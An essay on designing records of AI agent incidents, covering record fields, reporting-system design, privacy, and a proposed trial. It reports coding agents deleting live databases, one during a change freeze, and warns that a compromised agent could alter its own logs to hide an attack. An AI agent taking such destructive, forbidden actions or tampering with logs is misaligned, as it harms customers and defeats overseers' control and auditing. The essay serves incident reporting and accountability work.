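|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command | Delete the live database | Replay it in the test | Describe the breach | No, because the test uses it |
| Agent and model versions | Copied from the logs | Compare with later versions | Little | No, because software fills it in |
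| Safeguard | A person must approve deletions | Test it before each release | List the steps taken | No, because the test would fail |
| Time of discovery | 9:10 on 3 March | None | Start the 72-hour clock | It won't change, but an error could go unnoticed |
| People affected | About 4,000 | None | Report the scale | Yes, the first estimate may stay |
| Recovery | Complete after 30 hours | None after the repair | Assess the risk | Yes, if more losses emerge |
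| Effect on customers | 60 missed rentals | None | Assess the risk | Yes, as late complaints arrive |

The fields that describe harm to people are the most likely to become inaccurate. Engineers can prevent the next deletion without knowing that 60 customers missed their rentals, and the lawyer may not look at the record again after sending the report. Three months later, an auditor could check these fields against complaints and refunds.

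The release test also gives teams a reason to hide incidents. If every recorded incident can delay a release, a team with a deadline may decide not to count a small deletion as an incident, much as the staff in Grudin's story stopped reporting priority problems. Software could reduce this temptation by opening a draft record whenever an agent runs a destructive command, and the auditor could check whether anyone closed a draft without a good reason.

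Other companies would also benefit from the test. About nine months before the PocketOS case, a Replit agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. A public test based on that case might have led hosting companies to check what an agent with a valid key could delete.

### McGregor's proposals

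A company that fears lawsuits may not want to write down even its own version of this record. McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. For the bicycle company, the requirement might be that an agent can't delete live data unless a person approves. Engineers could build and test that safeguard without reading about the missed rentals. McGregor admits that this process will take careful design and is working on it with Arcadia Impact, which helped launch Inspect Evals.

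McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents and to label them clearly as such. Governments already know how to collect security data through systems such as CVE, and most people accept that sharing it benefits both companies and the public. A government list of harms that could help people sue powerful companies would face much more opposition. He hopes governments will add other AI incidents once they have the staff and procedures to handle them.

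Both proposals would keep many harms from the public. Outsiders could not tell from a requirement about deletions that anyone had lost data, or whether the lawyers had translated every incident or only the convenient ones. A security collection would probably leave out the bicycle company's deletion because nobody attacked the agent. It would also miss a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in an ordinary conversation. Yet nearly all the failures in the Agent Incident Registry that involved no attacker did real harm.

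Some evidence supports McGregor's view of the problem. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer documents when they fear having them used in court. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. The survey measured only what physicians said they would do, and a company's lawyers may react differently.

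The same evidence is a reason for caution about the remedy, because lawyers who control the account of what went wrong may keep it too brief for engineers to learn from. Wei and Heim also cite cases where manufacturers used confidential settlements to avoid disclosing product defects. To reduce this risk, a company could let an outside auditor confidentially compare its logs with the lawyers' requirements, then publish the number of incidents of each type. Some companies would refuse unless a law or a large customer required it.

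McGregor's advice that governments start with security incidents is easier to defend if they would otherwise collect nothing. In that case, this approach would sacrifice little, provided that governments later widened the collection. But if lawmakers are willing to cover other harms now, starting with security would delay records of the incidents that hurt the public most directly.

### Who should receive reports, and for what purpose?

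Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that designers have to make. The most important is the system's purpose, which influences most of the other choices. Some systems help people learn from mistakes and others hold companies responsible for harm. Few do both well, because a company is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it.

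| Choice | Systems for learning | Systems for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Often an agency that can't punish | Usually a regulator |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Usually not | Often, for companies |
| How serious an event to report | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Who knows the reporter's name | Few people or nobody | Usually the regulator, if a company reports |
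| What happens next | Analysts share lessons | Regulators investigate or impose penalties |

Designers still have to choose whether the records cover safety incidents, security incidents, violations of people's rights or some combination. The EU's AI Act covers safety incidents and rights violations under one reporting duty, but most of the systems Wei and Heim examine do not.

A record that serves engineers belongs with those kept for learning, and it should include near misses because they are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. The bicycle company could learn as much from a deletion that an engineer stopped in time as from one that went through.

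The engineer's record and the legal report can still share fields. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. If both documents took the time of the incident and the number of people affected from a single entry, the company would save work and prevent contradictions. But engineers may write less candidly if a regulator will read everything, so the company should send the shared fields without the engineers' notes.

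NASA's aviation reporting scheme is the usual model for learning systems. It has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to legal protection and the aviation industry's involvement in its design. American railways have a similar confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those later left because they considered it ineffective.

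The railway scheme suggests that confidentiality isn't enough to recruit companies that see no benefit for themselves. AI companies may be just as hard to recruit. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete intensely and reveal little about their models, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help run one of the other aviation schemes.

Several kinds of reporter can make a record more complete. One study estimated that people reported 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. For AI agents, the hosting company, the developer, the business and its customers might each know about incidents that the others missed.

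Compulsory reports can reduce harm even if nobody uses them at work. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. The study did not measure how accurate the reports were. It also found that where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A law has to define incidents precisely enough to close such gaps.

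### Privacy and punishment in agent incidents

Investigating an agent's mistake can require a lot of private information. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts, including McGregor, to list what a report on a security incident should cover. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools it used, its permissions and who gave it the task. It also distinguishes how much freedom the agent had by design from how much it used during the incident. Much of this information would also help explain accidents like the bicycle company's, where the agent had access its task did not require.

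A company may have to log all of this to find the cause, but it doesn't have to disclose everything it logs. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, with different levels of detail for the public, technical investigations and courts. Each category should be broad enough to contain many incidents. For example, a public entry for "car-rental software, coding agent, 30-hour outage, April 2026" would identify PocketOS without naming it.

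An engineer can't write a regression test from a record that contains only "coding agent, data loss", but a more detailed record can expose private information. One solution is to remove names, keys and customer data, then share the technical version with other engineers. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it saves a recording, and keeps the structure that the tests need. Someone should still check the result, since the order of events or an unusual product could reveal the company.

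Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs to hide an attack, so companies should store logs where the agent can't change them. The AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory so gradually that the evidence may be deleted before anyone notices.

Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence. The rules also require identifying details to be removed. This shows that a legal duty to report can coexist with protection for the person who reports. Under similar rules, an engineer who left a powerful key on a laptop could admit it without fear of punishment, while the company would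 still have to compensate its customers.

### A trial that could prove the idea wrong

Wei and Heim call for experiments with users, and a randomised trial could separate the effects of using records from the effects of auditing them. Researchers would assign teams that run AI agents to one of four groups. The first would get a working tool that turns incident records into release tests, the second would get regular audits, the third would get both, and the fourth would carry on as before. The first three groups should have the same number of staff hours for maintaining records, because a better result might otherwise reflect only extra labour.

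To find missing entries, the researchers need a list of incidents that doesn't come from the teams' own records. Reviewers who have not seen those records could read a random sample of agent logs and customer complaints from every team. After a year, the researchers would compare the groups on three measures:

- **Missing entries:** the share of the reviewers' incidents that the team had not recorded.
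- **Errors:** the share of fields that contradict the logs or complaints, counted separately for fields the tool uses and fields it doesn't.
- **Age:** the number of days between a change in the facts and the matching change in the record.

With the teams' permission, the researchers could also plant harmless mistakes in some entries and time how long people take to correct them.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose teams normally record 60% of their incidents, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. If reviewers found ten incidents per team, and incidents within a team were only slightly alike, each of the four groups would need about 30 teams. Few companies have 120 teams running agents, so several companies would have to take part.

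A cheaper trial could randomise fields instead of teams. Each team would use a working tool that relies on half of the optional fields, chosen at random, so money, staff and legal duties would be the same for both halves. This would show whether use improves a field, but not whether it leads people to record more incidents.

The researchers should decide in advance what would count against the idea. The idea would fail its easiest test if the fields the tool relies on were no more accurate than in the group that carried on as before. If audits alone did as well as the tool in the same number of hours, using the records would have no special advantage. An even worse result would be if the tool group's entries were more accurate but more of its incidents were missing, because that would suggest that teams had left incidents out to keep their releases on schedule.
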